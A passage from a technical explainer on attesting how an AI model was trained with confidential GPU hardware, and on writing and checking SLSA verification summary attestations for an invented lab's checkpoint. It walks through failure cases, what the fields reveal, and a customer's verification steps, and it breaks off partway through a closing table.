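1. When the virtual machine starts, the training program creates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
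2. It fills the quote's 64-byte field with a digest of the verifier's nonce, the public key and the eight GPU reports.
3. It computes digests of the data and the starting checkpoint as it loads them.
4. At the end of the segment, it computes the new checkpoint's digest and signs a record of all these digests, the run's identifier and the segment number.

The verifier can then use the checkpoint's digest to find the signed record, check the signature against the public key, and use the quote to tie that key to an approved image and eight genuine GPUs. A researcher cannot attach the record to other weights without the private key, which the approved program must never release.

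Existing formats can accommodate this. Intel's sample token includes a nonce and a public key among the data from the virtual machine. Duddu and colleagues suggest the same shortcut for running a finished model. They propose attesting a key once and then signing each output with it, which is much faster than requesting a hardware attestation every time.

Everything still depends on the program in the approved image. Duddu and colleagues handle this by giving their checking software a list of known enclave measurements and the kinds of statement allowed for each. The outside verifier could keep a similar list and reject records about training signed by an image approved only for preparing data.

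### Sixty-four results and one failure

Each of the lab's 16 nodes starts four times, so the verifier needs 64 combined results, one per start. All 16 nodes sign a record for each segment, and the records link the segments through their checkpoints.

| Segment | Starting weights | Checkpoint saved at the end | Combined results needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Newly initialized | A | 16 |
| 2 | A | B | 16 |
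| 3 | B | C | 16 |
| 4 | C | D, which the lab ships | 16 |

For each segment, the verifier confirms that the 16 results contain the right nonces, list 128 different GPUs, and show an approved image on every node. It checks that the nodes' signatures match the public keys in those results. It then compares digests across segment boundaries to confirm that segment 2 loaded the checkpoint that segment 1 saved, and so on up to D.

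Suppose one result is missing. NRAS was briefly unavailable when node 11 started segment 3, the lab's software did not retry, and training went ahead. The verifier has 63 valid results out of 64, but the run fails rule 1.

The verifier cannot dismiss the missing result as negligible, because the nodes combine their work at every step of training, and a single node with altered software could influence all the weights. Segment 4 then started from checkpoint C, so any such influence would have carried into the model that the lab shipped. The verifier has no evidence either way about whether anything went wrong on node 11.

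The lab cannot fill the gap by attesting node 11 afterwards, because a new report would describe the node's present state. If the node had saved its original signed reports, and the verifier had received a copy at the time, the hardware attestation service might still be able to appraise them. The policy should explicitly allow late appraisal, since the lab is not responsible for an outage at NVIDIA. If the reports no longer exist, the lab has to retrain segments 3 and 4 from checkpoint B. With segments of equal length, this would take another 15 days and 46,080 GPU-hours.

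A better design would prevent the segment from starting until all 16 nodes had passed. The lab could encrypt its training data and have a key service withhold the decryption key until then. In the draft by Kostal and colleagues, the recipient of a result is likewise expected to release secrets only if every component passes. The lab would then lose a few minutes to the outage instead of two weeks.

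### What can change after the start

If the segments are equal, each lasts seven and a half days, but the hardware results describe only a moment at the start. Kostal and colleagues state that a result reflects the machine's state only at the time it collected the evidence. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the training program on the second day could change the program's behavior without altering its start-up measurements.

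The lab could attest more often, with daily checks producing 480 combined results over the run and hourly checks 11,520. Spoczynski and colleagues warn that continuous attestation of every component adds significant overhead, and suggest full checks at critical stages with lighter ones in between. More frequent checks would reveal a GPU that had restarted with different firmware. They would be less useful for detecting a compromised program, because the launch measurement stays the same. The four registers could record software that started later, but only if the approved image measured it. In Intel's sample token, one of the registers is all zeros, which suggests the software had recorded nothing there.

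Another approach is to check the computation itself. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system for GPUs without confidential features, in which a protected environment on the CPU keeps the model's state and recomputes a random sample of the GPU's work. This could catch wrong results at any point in the run. However, the system is designed for differentially private training, which limits what a model can reveal about any one training record, and the verifier should not assume it would work as well for a large ordinary model.

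Traffic between the 16 nodes is a separate weakness, because someone who altered the weight updates they exchange could change the model without affecting any hardware report. *C8s* (2026) proposes a version of Kubernetes, a common system for managing clusters, in which nodes communicate over encrypted connections tied to attestation. Each node's combined report also includes GPU evidence. If the lab's approved image accepted only connections of this kind, the verifier could infer that the nodes had exchanged updates only with other approved nodes.

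Fast training networks may not fit this model. Gan and Ghodsi describe NVIDIA's GPUDirect, which moves data between a GPU and another device without passing it through the CPU. Encryption software running on the CPU would not protect that traffic. The lab would have to send its updates through the CPU, which would probably be slower, or provide evidence of another form of protection. Laminator and Atlas do not settle how to do this at the scale of the invented run.

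Finally, the digests that rule 4 requires do not show whether a dataset is what its label says. Duddu and colleagues rely on outside certificates for facts such as where a dataset came from. They can also run a measured program over the data and attest to what it found. In tests, they attested the distribution of race and sex in two datasets, with overheads between 0.36% and 2.05%. A similar program could search the lab's data for prohibited sources without showing the data to anyone, but if it relied on the records' labels, it would miss prohibited records that the lab had relabeled. To catch those, the verifier would have to inspect a sample of the records or ask the supplier what it had provided.

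## Filling in and signing the summary without giving away the evidence

Suppose all 64 node start-ups passed, and the verifier has found that checkpoint D satisfies all six rules. The verifier must now record that finding in a VSA that the lab can show to anyone. Most of the fields are harmless, but a few could help a competitor work out the size of the lab's cluster or what data it used.

The listing below shows the statement the verifier would sign. It leaves out two fixed strings that identify the in-toto and VSA formats, and it shortens the digests. The identifiers are invented, and a real issuer would probably use web addresses for most of them.

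```json
{
  "subject": [
    {
      "name": "release-manifest",
      "digest": {"sha256": "91d4..."}
    }
  ],
  "predicate": {
    "verifier": {
      "id": "urn:example:training-verifier",
      "version": {"appraisal-tool": "2.4.1"}
    },
    "timeVerified": "2026-10-05T14:00:00Z",
    "resourceUri": "s3://example-lab-releases/model-1/",
    "policy": {
      "uri": "urn:example:attested-training-policy:1",
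      "digest": {"sha256": "3b7f..."}
    },
    "inputAttestations": [
      {"digest": {"sha256": "c02a..."}}
    ],
    "verificationResult": "PASSED",
    "verifiedLevels": ["EXAMPLE_ATTESTED_TRAINING_V1"],
    "dependencyLevels": null,
    "slsaVersion": "1.2"
  }
}
```

| Field | Required? | What the relying party learns | What it may give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| `subject` | Yes, with a digest; the name is optional | Which files the verdict covers | A product's internal name |
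| `verifier.id` | Yes | Who is responsible for the verdict | The lab's relationship with that verifier |
| `verifier.version` | No | Which tools the verifier used | That the verifier used a tool with a known flaw |
| `timeVerified` | No | When the verifier reached its verdict | Roughly when training ended |
| `resourceUri` | Yes | Where to get the checkpoint | Storage locations, or a customer's name |
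| `policy` | Yes, with a URI; the digest is recommended | Which rules applied | The rules, to anyone who can open the document |
| `inputAttestations` | No | Which attestations the verifier used | The size and structure of the run |
| `verificationResult` | Yes | Whether the checkpoint passed | A failure, if anyone releases the VSA |
| `verifiedLevels` | Yes | The exact claim, here the custom value | That the lab used confidential hardware |
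| `dependencyLevels` | No | How many dependencies reached each SLSA level | Roughly how many datasets and components the run used |
| `slsaVersion` | No | Which version of SLSA the verifier followed | Almost nothing |

Some optional fields, such as `timeVerified`, matter more here than for ordinary software. Rule 3 depends on which firmware the chip makers had revoked by the time of the appraisal, and without that date the customer could not tell which revocations the verifier had taken into account.

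The `resourceUri` field should normally contain the address where the lab expects the customer to download the checkpoint. If each customer has a separate storage area, that address could reveal who the customers are. SLSA allows another value if the producer tells customers through another channel what to expect, so the lab could use one neutral product identifier in every copy of the VSA.

An empty `dependencyLevels` object, `{}`, means that the artifact has no dependencies, which would be false for a model trained on a dataset. Setting the field to `null` or leaving it out means that the verifier makes no claim about dependencies, which is correct here.

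### What a list of attestations reveals

In the invented run, the verifier used 64 combined hardware results, 64 segment records signed by the nodes, and one provenance statement from the lab, for a total of 129 items. It could leave out `inputAttestations`, because SLSA allows this for verifiers that do not support the field. But if the list contains anything, it must cover every attestation the verifier used, so the verifier cannot list only the provenance statement.

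SLSA distinguishes its own attestations from hardware attestations, so on a narrow reading the 64 hardware results would not count. That reading would be convenient for the lab but risky for the verifier, because the custom value is mostly a claim about hardware and a list without those results would leave out the most important evidence.

A full list discloses a lot even if nobody can open the items on it. A competitor who sees 64 hardware results can infer that the number of nodes times the number of starts is 64. That leaves seven combinations, from one node that started 64 times to 64 nodes that started once. Any hint about the cluster or the number of restarts would narrow these down to 16 nodes and four starts. At eight GPUs per node, the competitor could then calculate the size of the cluster and, given the length of the run, make a good estimate of what the run cost.

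Each entry must contain a digest and should contain a URI for fetching the attestation. The listing above omits the URI because one ending in `segment-3/node-11` would reveal to the competitor what they would otherwise have to calculate.

The lab would also have to change its policy, because Rule 1, as worded earlier, is public and mentions 16 nodes and four segments. Shortening the list in the VSA would not hide those numbers if readers could still find them in the policy. The public rule should instead require that "every node passed attestation at the start of every segment", and the private annex should contain the counts.

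Digests can also reveal that two models are related. If the lab trains a second model from checkpoint B and gets a VSA for it too, both VSAs will list the same 32 hardware results from segments 1 and 2. Anyone comparing them would discover that the models share half of checkpoint D's training history.

### Why list any evidence at all

A digest in a signed VSA commits both the lab and the verifier to specific records, which is a reason to include the field even though these risks might make the lab prefer to omit it. The lab cannot later replace an embarrassing log with a cleaner one without being detected, and the verifier cannot claim after a dispute that it had relied on other records.

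The digests let others inspect the evidence later without having to trust the lab to supply the right files. A regulator could ask for the evidence two years after the VSA was issued, or an auditor could examine a sample, and either could confirm that they had received the same files the verifier used.

A commitment shows which records the verifier received, but not whether they are true, since a digest can be computed from false records too. It also doesn't preserve the records. If the lab and the verifier both delete them, the digest is useless, so the policy should state who keeps the evidence and for how long.

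### When a digest hides its content

The policy's private annex needed a random string because, without one, a competitor could guess the annex's contents and check the guess against the digest. The same risk applies to the records behind the VSA, and it is greater for records that are easier to guess.

Gradle's *Policy Scan Predicate* contains an apparently accidental example. It documents a detailed record that the company's Provenance Governor publishes alongside its VSAs. The sample digest for the record begins `e3b0c442`, and anyone can get the same digest by running SHA-256 on an empty file. The sample value is evidently a placeholder, and a reader can tell this without seeing the record.

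The hardware results in the invented run are safe from this kind of guessing because each contains the verifier's unpredictable nonce and a signature that only the hardware attestation service could have produced. The checkpoint is also safe from a competitor without the weights, but one with a leaked copy could use the digest in `subject` to confirm that the copy was genuine.

The lab's provenance is more vulnerable. If the lab trained on a well-known public dataset with published code, a competitor might be able to guess everything in the record except the start and finish times. If each time falls within a known 30-day window and is recorded to the nearest second, there are about 6.7 trillion combinations. A computer testing a billion per second would try them all in less than two hours, and a match would confirm the dataset, the code and the settings all at once.

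The issuer could also make the digest harder to match by computing it from the whole signed envelope, because a competitor could not produce the lab's signature. Gradle uses only the envelope's payload, which excludes the signature.

A more dependable defense, also used for the annex, is to put a long random value, say 32 bytes, in each record before signing it. SLSA allows extension fields in provenance, so the lab could add this value without breaking the format. The digest would still work as a commitment, since an auditor who received the record would also get the random value in it. Each record needs its own value, or an auditor who had seen one record could use its value to guess the contents of others.

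Random values protect only the contents of the records. The list would still have 129 entries, and two VSAs that listed the same record would still show the same digest.

### One record in place of 129

The obvious way to hide the count is to put all 129 digests in a single document, a manifest, and list only the manifest in the VSA. SLSA does not describe this design, so whether it conforms has to be inferred from the wording of the specification.

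The field must contain "information on all the attestations used to perform verification", and a digest of the manifest arguably meets that requirement indirectly. But each entry must also contain a digest of "the attestation", and a plain manifest is a list, not one of the attestations that the verifier used. The 129 attestations the verifier did use would have no entries of their own, so a strict reader would probably reject the VSA's list as incomplete.

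The verifier could get around this by working in two stages:

1. An appraisal service checks all 129 items. It then signs a record containing the digest and result of each item, its finding on each of the six rules, and a random value.
2. A separate issuing service reads only that record, confirms that it satisfies the policy, and signs the VSA.

The second stage uses exactly one attestation, so the list in the listing above is complete with a single entry. This design, like the manifest, was invented for this example, although SLSA already allows something similar for dependencies. A verifier can rely on a VSA that somebody else issued for a dependency instead of checking the dependency's provenance again.

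One could reasonably object that the two stages are one verification by one organization, split up to shorten a list. The objection would be weaker if the two services had separate software and signing keys, so that the issuing service could reject a record that did not satisfy the policy. If a verifier ran both stages in a single program, the separation would be only nominal.

The two-stage record seems better than omitting `inputAttestations` and putting the manifest's digest in an extension field. SLSA allows extension fields in a VSA if their names are URIs, but it requires consumers to ignore fields they do not recognize, so ordinary tools would ignore the digest. SLSA's stated reason for allowing verifiers to omit `inputAttestations` is that they might not support it; it does not mention secrecy.

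The drawback is that the customer can no longer see how much evidence there was. A VSA based on one hardware result would look the same as one based on 64. The customer has to rely on the policy for that, which is another reason rule 1 has to be public and the policy needs a digest.

An auditor who wanted to inspect a single node's result would also have to see the whole record, including all 129 digests. If the lab objected, the appraisal service could arrange the digests in a hash tree, combining them in pairs until one digest is left. The lab could then prove that a result was in the tree by revealing it and at most eight other digests. The hash tree is probably not worth the trouble for a regulator with a right to see the evidence anyway.

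### What existing issuers disclose

Oracle has the closest existing case to the lab's. Its *How to use Verification Summary Attestations* describes VSAs for the Graal Development Kit (GDK), a set of Java software modules. The GDK team has to keep the details of its build pipeline confidential, so Macaron examines the provenance and the team publishes only the resulting VSA with the software. The guide's sample VSA, from September 2024, covers four files and lists no input attestations.

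The VSA includes the full text of the policy, which requires the provenance to match a separate file of expected values, including the software image used for the build and the address of the source repository. Oracle publishes a template of that file with placeholders, but the VSA does not contain the real values, so a customer can learn what kind of check Oracle made without seeing them.

This resembles the split between a public policy and a private annex, but the VSA has no digest of the completed file. If Oracle later changed the expected values, an outsider could not tell which ones had applied. The `verifier.id` is the address of the Macaron tool, which anyone can download and run, so a customer would have to identify the responsible organization from the signing key.

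SignPath, a code-signing company, creates provenance and a VSA as separate files with separate signatures, according to its *Attestations*. A software publisher can therefore release the VSA and keep the provenance private. According to SignPath's *SLSA Attestations*, the VSA is easier to share because it omits the technical details of the build. The lab could not simply buy this service, though, because SignPath does not attest builds on systems its customers operate.

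According to Gradle's *Evaluating Policies*, Provenance Governor stores each VSA alongside the artifact's other attestations and lists the attestations it evaluated. The list also includes the detailed record mentioned above, which contains the result for each policy and a copy of the policy as it stood at the time. This record resembles the appraisal record in the two-stage design but serves the opposite purpose, because Gradle wants readers to find the evidence easily. It supplements the other inputs rather than replacing them.

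That works well inside a company where the readers of a VSA are also allowed to see the evidence. It would be awkward for a lab that sent the VSA to outsiders. Even if they could not open the links, they could read the package's name, version and storage type in the sample URIs. The sample `verifier.id` also gives the package and version.

These details are still changing. Gradle's *Release History* shows that the product gained VSAs in December 2025 and the detailed record in March 2026. An April 2026 release made VSAs name the service's public address as the verifier when the service runs behind a reverse proxy, a server that relays outside requests. Before that, some VSAs presumably contained an internal address. An issuer that changes its identifier should warn its customers, because their software may still check for the old one.

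The Source Track takes the most open approach. Under SLSA's *Source* requirements, anyone who may access a version of the source code must also be able to fetch its VSA and, from Level 2 up, the provenance behind it. The VSA is a convenience, since each source control system may record provenance in its own format. This openness does little harm because the reader already has the code. The track is still new, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists SLSA's own tool for it as a proof of concept.

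SLSA lets an organization add its own properties to these VSAs, and the prefix `ORG_SOURCE_INTERNAL_` marks those not meant for outside consumers. Anyone who receives the VSA can still read every property, so a lab that used a similar label in `verifiedLevels` should expect outsiders to see it.

ActiveState, which supplies open-source packages, provides both the provenance and the VSA for an artifact. It says a single query returns links to both.

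Oracle withholds the provenance, SignPath lets the publisher withhold it, and the others make it available to the VSA's recipients. Their documented formats also differ from version 1.2 of the specification in several places.

| Issuer | Documented choice | What version 1.2 asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The policy's text is in the VSA, with no policy URI | A policy URI is mandatory |
| Oracle | `verifiedLevels` is an empty list | The field is mandatory, and consumers must find the value they expect in it |
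| Oracle | The sample for a source repository has no subject digest | In-toto, on which the VSA is built, makes the digest mandatory |
| SignPath | `resourceUri` identifies the publisher's certificate | A download address is recommended, but other values are allowed |
| Gradle | The format has no `verifiedLevels` field | The field is mandatory |
| SLSA's Source Track | The sample policy has a URI but no digest | The digest is recommended |

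The empty or missing `verifiedLevels` would matter most to the lab's customer, because that field holds the training claim. A tool that followed Oracle's or Gradle's documented format would have nowhere to put the claim, so both companies' tools would need changes before the outside verifier could use them for `EXAMPLE_ATTESTED_TRAINING_V1`.

Oracle's inline policy lacks the required URI, but the verifier's signature covers its full text, so nobody can alter the rules afterwards and the customer does not have to fetch them. The outside verifier could include the public part of its policy in the same way, as long as it also supplied the URI.

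### Getting the subject wrong

Large checkpoints are usually sharded (split across several files), so there are several ways to issue a valid VSA for the wrong thing. Suppose the lab ships checkpoint D as 48 weight files, a configuration file, and a tokenizer file, which controls how the model divides text into pieces.

During training, each of the 128 GPUs might save its own part of the model, producing 128 files. The lab then merges them into the 48 it ships. The weights are the same, but every digest is different. If the verifier copies the digests of the 128 training files into `subject`, none of them will match the files the customer receives. To satisfy rule 6, the approved program has to merge the files inside the protected environment and record the digests of the files the lab will release.

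Listing all 50 released files as separate subjects is also risky, because in-toto treats each subject as a single artifact and matches it only by digest. A tool that checks one digest, as SignPath's sample command does, would confirm one file and leave the other 49 unchecked. Someone could combine half the weight files from checkpoint D with half from another model that had its own VSA. Every file would then match a passing VSA, although nobody had trained the combined model.

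If the subject covers only the weights, someone could change how the model behaves by swapping the tokenizer or the configuration file without invalidating the VSA.

Existing tools for signing models deal with this by signing all the files together. In the format that OpenSSF, the foundation that hosts SLSA, promotes for models, one signature covers a list of every file and its digest. *model-signing 1.1.1*, the documentation for a software library, describes an in-toto statement whose subjects are pairs of file paths and digests. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the library can also compute digests for sharded files.

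The VSA in the listing adapts this idea. Its subject is the digest of one release manifest, which lists the name and digest of each of the 50 files. The customer's software checks the manifest against the VSA and then every file against the manifest. Unlike with the manifest of evidence, there is no doubt that the specification allows this, because the release manifest is a file that the lab ships with the model. The policy should define "checkpoint" in the custom value as all the files listed in the manifest.

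The verifier should also not add digests from older algorithms for convenience. If a subject has several digests, in-toto needs only one of them to match. Researchers have shown how to construct two different files with the same SHA-1 digest. A dishonest lab could prepare two such manifests, submit one to the verifier and ship the other. The SHA-256 digests would differ, but a tool that accepted SHA-1 would still report a match. Customers and verifiers have to agree on acceptable algorithms, and SHA-256 alone is enough here.

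### A policy without a digest

A policy URI identifies a document but does not fix its contents. Suppose the verifier omits the policy's digest and later edits rule 1 so that only one node in each segment has to pass attestation. The VSA's signature would still be valid, and the URI would still work. A new customer who opened the policy would read rules that the verifier had not applied to checkpoint D, and existing customers would have no proof that the rules had changed.

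The `V1` in the custom value does not prevent this, because the verifier has to remember to change it. A digest would reveal the edit. The verifier should also keep every version of the policy available, since a digest is little help to a customer who cannot find the document it was computed from. Gradle stores a copy of each policy in its detailed record for the same reason.

Gradle's sample contains a related mistake that a digest only partly fixes. The policy's URI is relative, starting with `/policies/` and omitting the server. Someone inside the company would know where to look, but an outside customer could not find the policy from the VSA alone.

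### One key for several identities

Before signing, the verifier has to decide which key belongs to which identity. SLSA requires consumers to accept only specific pairs of signer and verifier, so a key they trust for one `verifier.id` should not work for another. The issuer can defeat this protection by using the same key for several of its services.

Suppose the outside verifier also runs a trial service, where labs can test their evidence against relaxed rules. The two services have different identifiers but share a signing key. An attacker who breaks into the trial service could sign a VSA containing the main service's identifier. The customer's software would accept that VSA because it has the expected identifier and is signed with a trusted key.

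SLSA addresses the same danger for build platforms. Each mode of a platform that differs in security must have its own identifier and should have its own signer, so that a weaker mode does not compromise a stronger one. The rules for VSAs do not repeat this advice, but the same reasoning applies. SignPath follows the advice by using one certificate for the build systems it fully supports and another for those still in preview.

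Gradle, by contrast, signs VSAs with the same keys as its other attestations, and the verifier identifier in its sample differs for each package and policy scan. One key could therefore sign for many verifier identities. Four days after introducing VSAs, Gradle let users write policies that require particular signing keys, which it describes as a defense against verifier impersonation. This stops an outsider who has a different key, but it cannot distinguish between two identities that share a key.

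Careful customers cannot fully fix the mistake either. SLSA's *Source* guidance on verification suggests a table that maps each combination of public key and verifier identifier to the highest level the customer will accept from it. The customer could trust the real service and not the trial service, but whoever controlled the shared key could still write either identifier.

The outside verifier should therefore sign training VSAs with a separate key, keep that key away from the trial and appraisal services, and make its software stop if the key is unavailable. Gradle warns that its product generates unsigned VSAs when no key is configured. Anyone could have written an unsigned VSA for checkpoint D, even if all its fields were right.

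## Checking a summary as a customer

The customer now has the lab's 50 model files, the release manifest and the signed VSA. Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification requires anyone relying on a VSA to perform seven checks. The sample VSA passes all seven, but some VSAs that this customer should reject would also pass.

Before checking the VSA, the customer needs the verifier's public key and identifier, the address of the model it ordered, and the custom value it has agreed to accept. It should get these expected values from its contract or directly from the verifier. If it copies them from the VSA, they will match no matter what the VSA contains.

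### The seven mandatory checks

1. The customer verifies the envelope's signature with a public key it already trusts. This stops the lab, or anyone else, from writing its own VSA or altering a genuine one. If someone changed one character of the sample, the signature would no longer validate. The key should not come from the same download folder as the VSA, because an intruder who could replace one could replace both. Code for the Bazel Central Registry, a catalogue of software modules, avoids this problem. The copy that Pigweed hosts has Google's public key, verifier identifier and expected level written directly into the program.

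2. The customer computes the release manifest's SHA-256 digest and compares it with the one in `subject`, `91d4...`. This stops someone from attaching a genuine VSA to different weights. Software that checks provenance does the same comparison, and ReversingLabs, a security company, documents the error its customers see when it fails: "no matching subject digest found". SLSA's check ends at the subject, so the customer must then compare all 50 files with the manifest. A mismatch there may be innocent, since an interrupted download also changes a file's digest.

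3. The customer confirms that the predicate type is SLSA's fixed string for VSAs. This stops another kind of signed statement about the same checkpoint from passing as a verdict. GitHub's command-line tool used to have this weakness. According to GitHub's *Recent improvements to Artifact Attestations* (2025), verification succeeded if an artifact had any attestation at all, even a bare list of its software components. The tool now looks for provenance unless the user asks for something else. The customer should compare the whole string, because pkg.go.dev's *vsa* (2026) shows that Conforma, a policy-checking tool, uses a type that also ends in `verification_summary/v1` but starts with Conforma's own domain. A Conforma summary would fail this check.

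4. The customer confirms that the key from the first check belongs to the verifier named in `verifier.id`. Suppose the customer also trusts a licensing auditor, which signs VSAs about software licenses. Without this check, the auditor could sign a VSA in the training verifier's name. The signature would be valid, but the key and the name would not belong together.

5. The customer compares `resourceUri` with the address of the model it ordered. Suppose it orders the lab's newer model 2, and someone who controls the download server sends model 1 with model 1's genuine VSA. The signature and digest both match, and only `resourceUri` shows that the customer has the wrong model. The check would miss this if the lab gave every release the same address, such as one ending in `latest`.

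6. The customer confirms that `verificationResult` is `PASSED`. A verifier can also sign a VSA for a checkpoint that failed, and that VSA would have a valid signature and the right digest. Programmers should take the field's name from the list of checks. SLSA's worked examples still call it `slsaResult`, an error that version 1.2 corrected elsewhere, and software that looked for that name would not find it.

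7. The customer confirms that `verifiedLevels` contains `EXAMPLE_ATTESTED_TRAINING_V1`. This stops a pass on one claim from standing in for another. If the same verifier had assessed only the lab's build platform, its VSA might contain `SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_3` and nothing else, and the check would fail. Standard levels imply the levels below them, but custom values have no such order. A customer who will accept either `V1` or `V2` has to list both.

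### Running the checks with slsa-verifier

The SLSA project provides a command-line tool, slsa-verifier, whose `verify-vsa` command automates these checks. For the sample, the customer would run something like this:

```
slsa-verifier verify-vsa \
  --attestation-path=model-1-vsa.jsonl \
  --subject-digest=sha256:91d4... \
  --verifier-id=urn:example:training-verifier \
  --resource-uri=s3://example-lab-releases/model-1/ \
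  --verified-level=EXAMPLE_ATTESTED_TRAINING_V1 \
  --public-key-path=training-verifier.pem
```

The tool gained VSA support in version 2.6.0. For that version, pkg.go.dev's *options* (2024) lists settings for the expected digests, verifier identifier, resource URI and verified levels, and for the public key. These settings cover five of the seven checks. The other two checks, on the predicate type and the result, each have only one acceptable value, so the tool can test them without an option.

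The command takes the digest as text, so the customer has to compute it from the manifest they received. A digest copied from the lab's website would match the VSA even if the customer had the wrong files.

Custom values appear to work. Google Cloud's *Verify GKE control plane VM integrity* tells customers to run the same command with two expected levels, `SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_2` and `BCID_L1`, and the second is not a SLSA value. The tool's code also stores `verifiedLevels` as a plain list of strings, according to its pkg.go.dev documentation. The tool follows version 1.0 of the VSA format, but it should still read the sample because later minor versions are backwards compatible.

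A successful run of slsa-verifier ends with "PASSED: SLSA verification passed". This could mislead a manager who sees only that line, because the sample VSA makes no claim about any SLSA level. GitHub changed its own tool to print the policies it evaluated, which gives the user a better record of what the tool checked. A customer using slsa-verifier should save the full command with the output, and should also rerun the command once per option with a deliberately wrong value for that option, to check that the tool rejects the VSA each time.

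Version 2.6.0 of the tool has no options for checking the policy digest, the VSA's age or the input attestations. Chainguard, which supplies software images, lists 2.7.1 as the latest release, so a customer should look for newer options before writing its own checks. Any extra script should read these fields from the message whose signature the tool has verified, because someone could edit a separate, more readable copy without invalidating the signature.

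### Gaps in the seven checks

Under SLSA, checking the rest of the VSA is one optional step, in which the customer verifies any additional fields its goal requires. A VSA can therefore pass all seven checks even if the verifier used a weaker policy than the customer expects, or if the appraisal is old.

The seven checks would not catch a verifier that edited its policy and left `V1` unchanged. If the customer downloaded checkpoint D a year after the appraisal and NVIDIA had meanwhile revoked the firmware that the lab's GPUs used, the VSA would still pass the checks, because the verifier applied rule 3 correctly at the time. The customer could tell how old the VSA was only if the verifier had filled in the optional `timeVerified` field.

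The checks below are proposed additions for the invented run. SLSA permits them under its optional step but does not require any of them.

| Added check | What the customer does | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Compares the policy's digest with the digest of a version it has read and approved | A pass under weaker rules |
| Age | Requires `timeVerified`, and rejects a VSA older than an agreed limit | An appraisal that predates important revocations |
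| Evidence | Requires an entry in `inputAttestations` and keeps its digest | A verdict that commits the verifier to no particular records |
| Scope | Keeps a list of the values it will accept from each verifier | A trusted verifier making claims outside its competence |

The policy and age checks have a precedent in Conforma, formerly Enterprise Contract. Enterprise Contract's *ec validate vsa* describes a command that compares the policy embedded in a VSA with one the user supplies. The command also applies an age limit, 168 hours (one week) by default.

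A one-week limit would be too strict for the invented run. It suits a company that frequently rebuilds and rechecks its software, but the evidence about checkpoint D will never change, though people may learn more about the hardware and firmware behind it. A limit of perhaps 90 days would be more practical, provided that the verifier checks for revocations again before it issues a VSA with a new date. Without that check, the new date would give the customer no new information. Even with the limit, there must be a way to withdraw a bad VSA promptly.

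Each new model will have a new policy digest even if the six rules stay the same, because the public part of the policy contains the digest of the private annex, which changes with every run. When the customer orders model 2, it should compare the new public policy with the one it approved for model 1. If only the annex's digest has changed, it can approve the new version. Software could do this comparison, but a person should read any change beyond the annex's digest.

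The evidence check is the weakest of the four because the two-stage design hides how much evidence the verifier saw. All the customer can do is keep the digest, `c02a...`, in case an auditor needs to identify the records later.

If a VSA fails, Conforma's command also tries by default to validate the software image directly. A secretive lab's customers have no evidence to examine directly, so they have to reject the checkpoint or ask the verifier for a corrected VSA.

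### Full and limited delegation

A customer needs more or fewer of these additions depending on how much of the decision it wants to hand over. SLSA gives two examples.

One option is for the customer to delegate fully to the verifier, which SLSA likens to code signing. The customer performs the seven checks, expects `SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_UNEVALUATED`, and doesn't need to check other fields. The customer also agrees in advance to accept the result even if the verifier changes its rules.

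In the other example, the customer sets its own rule that the artifact must have reached at least Build Level 2. It accepts a VSA that contains Level 2 or Level 3 and rejects any other. According to SLSA, this protects the customer against the same threats as checking the provenance directly. This holds only if the verifier did its work properly, because a VSA gives no protection against a compromised verifier.

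A customer who requires the custom value `EXAMPLE_ATTESTED_TRAINING_V1` without ever having read the policy has delegated the whole decision, even though the string looks like a specific requirement. If the customer has read the policy's six rules and checks its digest, they have delegated only the work of applying the rules.

Full delegation may be reasonable for a small company that uses the model to draft marketing copy, since it would have little to add to the verifier's judgment. A hospital or a bank should probably use limited delegation, because it may later have to explain why it relied on the model, and the verifier's approval would be a poor explanation without the rules the verifier applied.

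### When the customer cannot download the model

The customer described so far has the files, but many customers only send requests to a model that the lab hosts and receive its answers. These customers can verify the VSA's signature and read its result, but they cannot compute the digest of weights they never receive.

Asking the lab for the digest would not solve this. The lab would supply `91d4...`, slsa-verifier would report a match, and the customer would still not know which model had answered its requests. The lab might be running checkpoint D, a version of D fine-tuned since the appraisal, or a smaller, cheaper model. Test questions could reveal a crude substitution, but they could not establish exactly which weights produced the answers.

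The hosted customer therefore needs separate evidence from the machine that serves the model. That evidence would have to establish several things:

- The machine has genuine hardware in an accepted state, and it signed its reports after the customer or its agent sent a fresh nonce.
- An approved serving program computed the digests of the files it loaded and matched them against the release manifest. The program must also be unable to switch to other weights later or forward requests to another machine.
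- The customer's encrypted connection ends inside the protected environment. The hardware report could include a digest of the connection's public key for this purpose. Without that link, the lab could attest one machine and answer from another.
- Every machine that handles the customer's requests meets these conditions. A large service spreads its traffic over many servers, and a report from one of them does not cover the rest.

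If the lab compresses the weights before serving them, either the approved serving program has to do the compression itself, starting from the files in the manifest, or the verifier has to issue a VSA for the compressed version.

The customer would also need to know which serving programs to accept. A verifier could examine a serving program and issue a second VSA for it, so the lab would not have to publish its code. The customer would then rely on one VSA for how the lab trained the model, another for the serving program, and a fresh hardware report to connect them.

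Google already uses VSAs for software that its customers run but never download. In Google Kubernetes Engine, Google operates the control plane, the virtual machines that direct each customer's cluster, and publishes a VSA for every control-plane image. A customer with a cluster on version 1.29 or later can find the name and ID of the image that started each machine in its logs, then download the matching VSA and run slsa-verifier with the image's ID in place of a digest. Separate logs record whether each machine passed integrity checks as it started.

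Google's platform assigns the ID. It is not a digest of the image's contents, and the customer cannot recompute it. *How we're making GKE more transparent with supply-chain attestation and SLSA* (Sghiouar and Levy, 2025) explains that the ID is unique and never changes, so it still identifies the right image if someone deletes that image and creates another with the same name. ReversingLabs does something similar for images it publishes on Amazon's cloud. It cannot sign them at upload, so it puts each image's identifier in a file and uses that file as the subject of its provenance.

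Google's method covers operating-system images, not model weights, but a lab could copy it by giving each checkpoint an ID and logging which one each server loaded. That would help a customer who trusted the lab and wanted to detect mistakes, such as a server still running last month's model. It would help much less if the customer doubted the lab's honesty, because the lab would write the logs. Google likewise assigns the IDs, supplies the logs and signs the VSAs for GKE. The invented lab's hosted customer needs a report signed by the hardware in place of the log that GKE's customers rely on.

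### Five VSAs for the same download

Suppose a customer has downloaded model 1, and all 50 files match the manifest. The customer uses limited delegation and applies the four added checks, with an age limit of 90 days. The table shows how the customer should treat five VSAs it might receive with the model in October 2026. Except where the table notes a difference, each VSA is identical to the sample and has a valid signature from the training verifier.

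| VSA | Seven mandatory checks | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample, unchanged | Pass | Accept | Every field has the value the customer expects |
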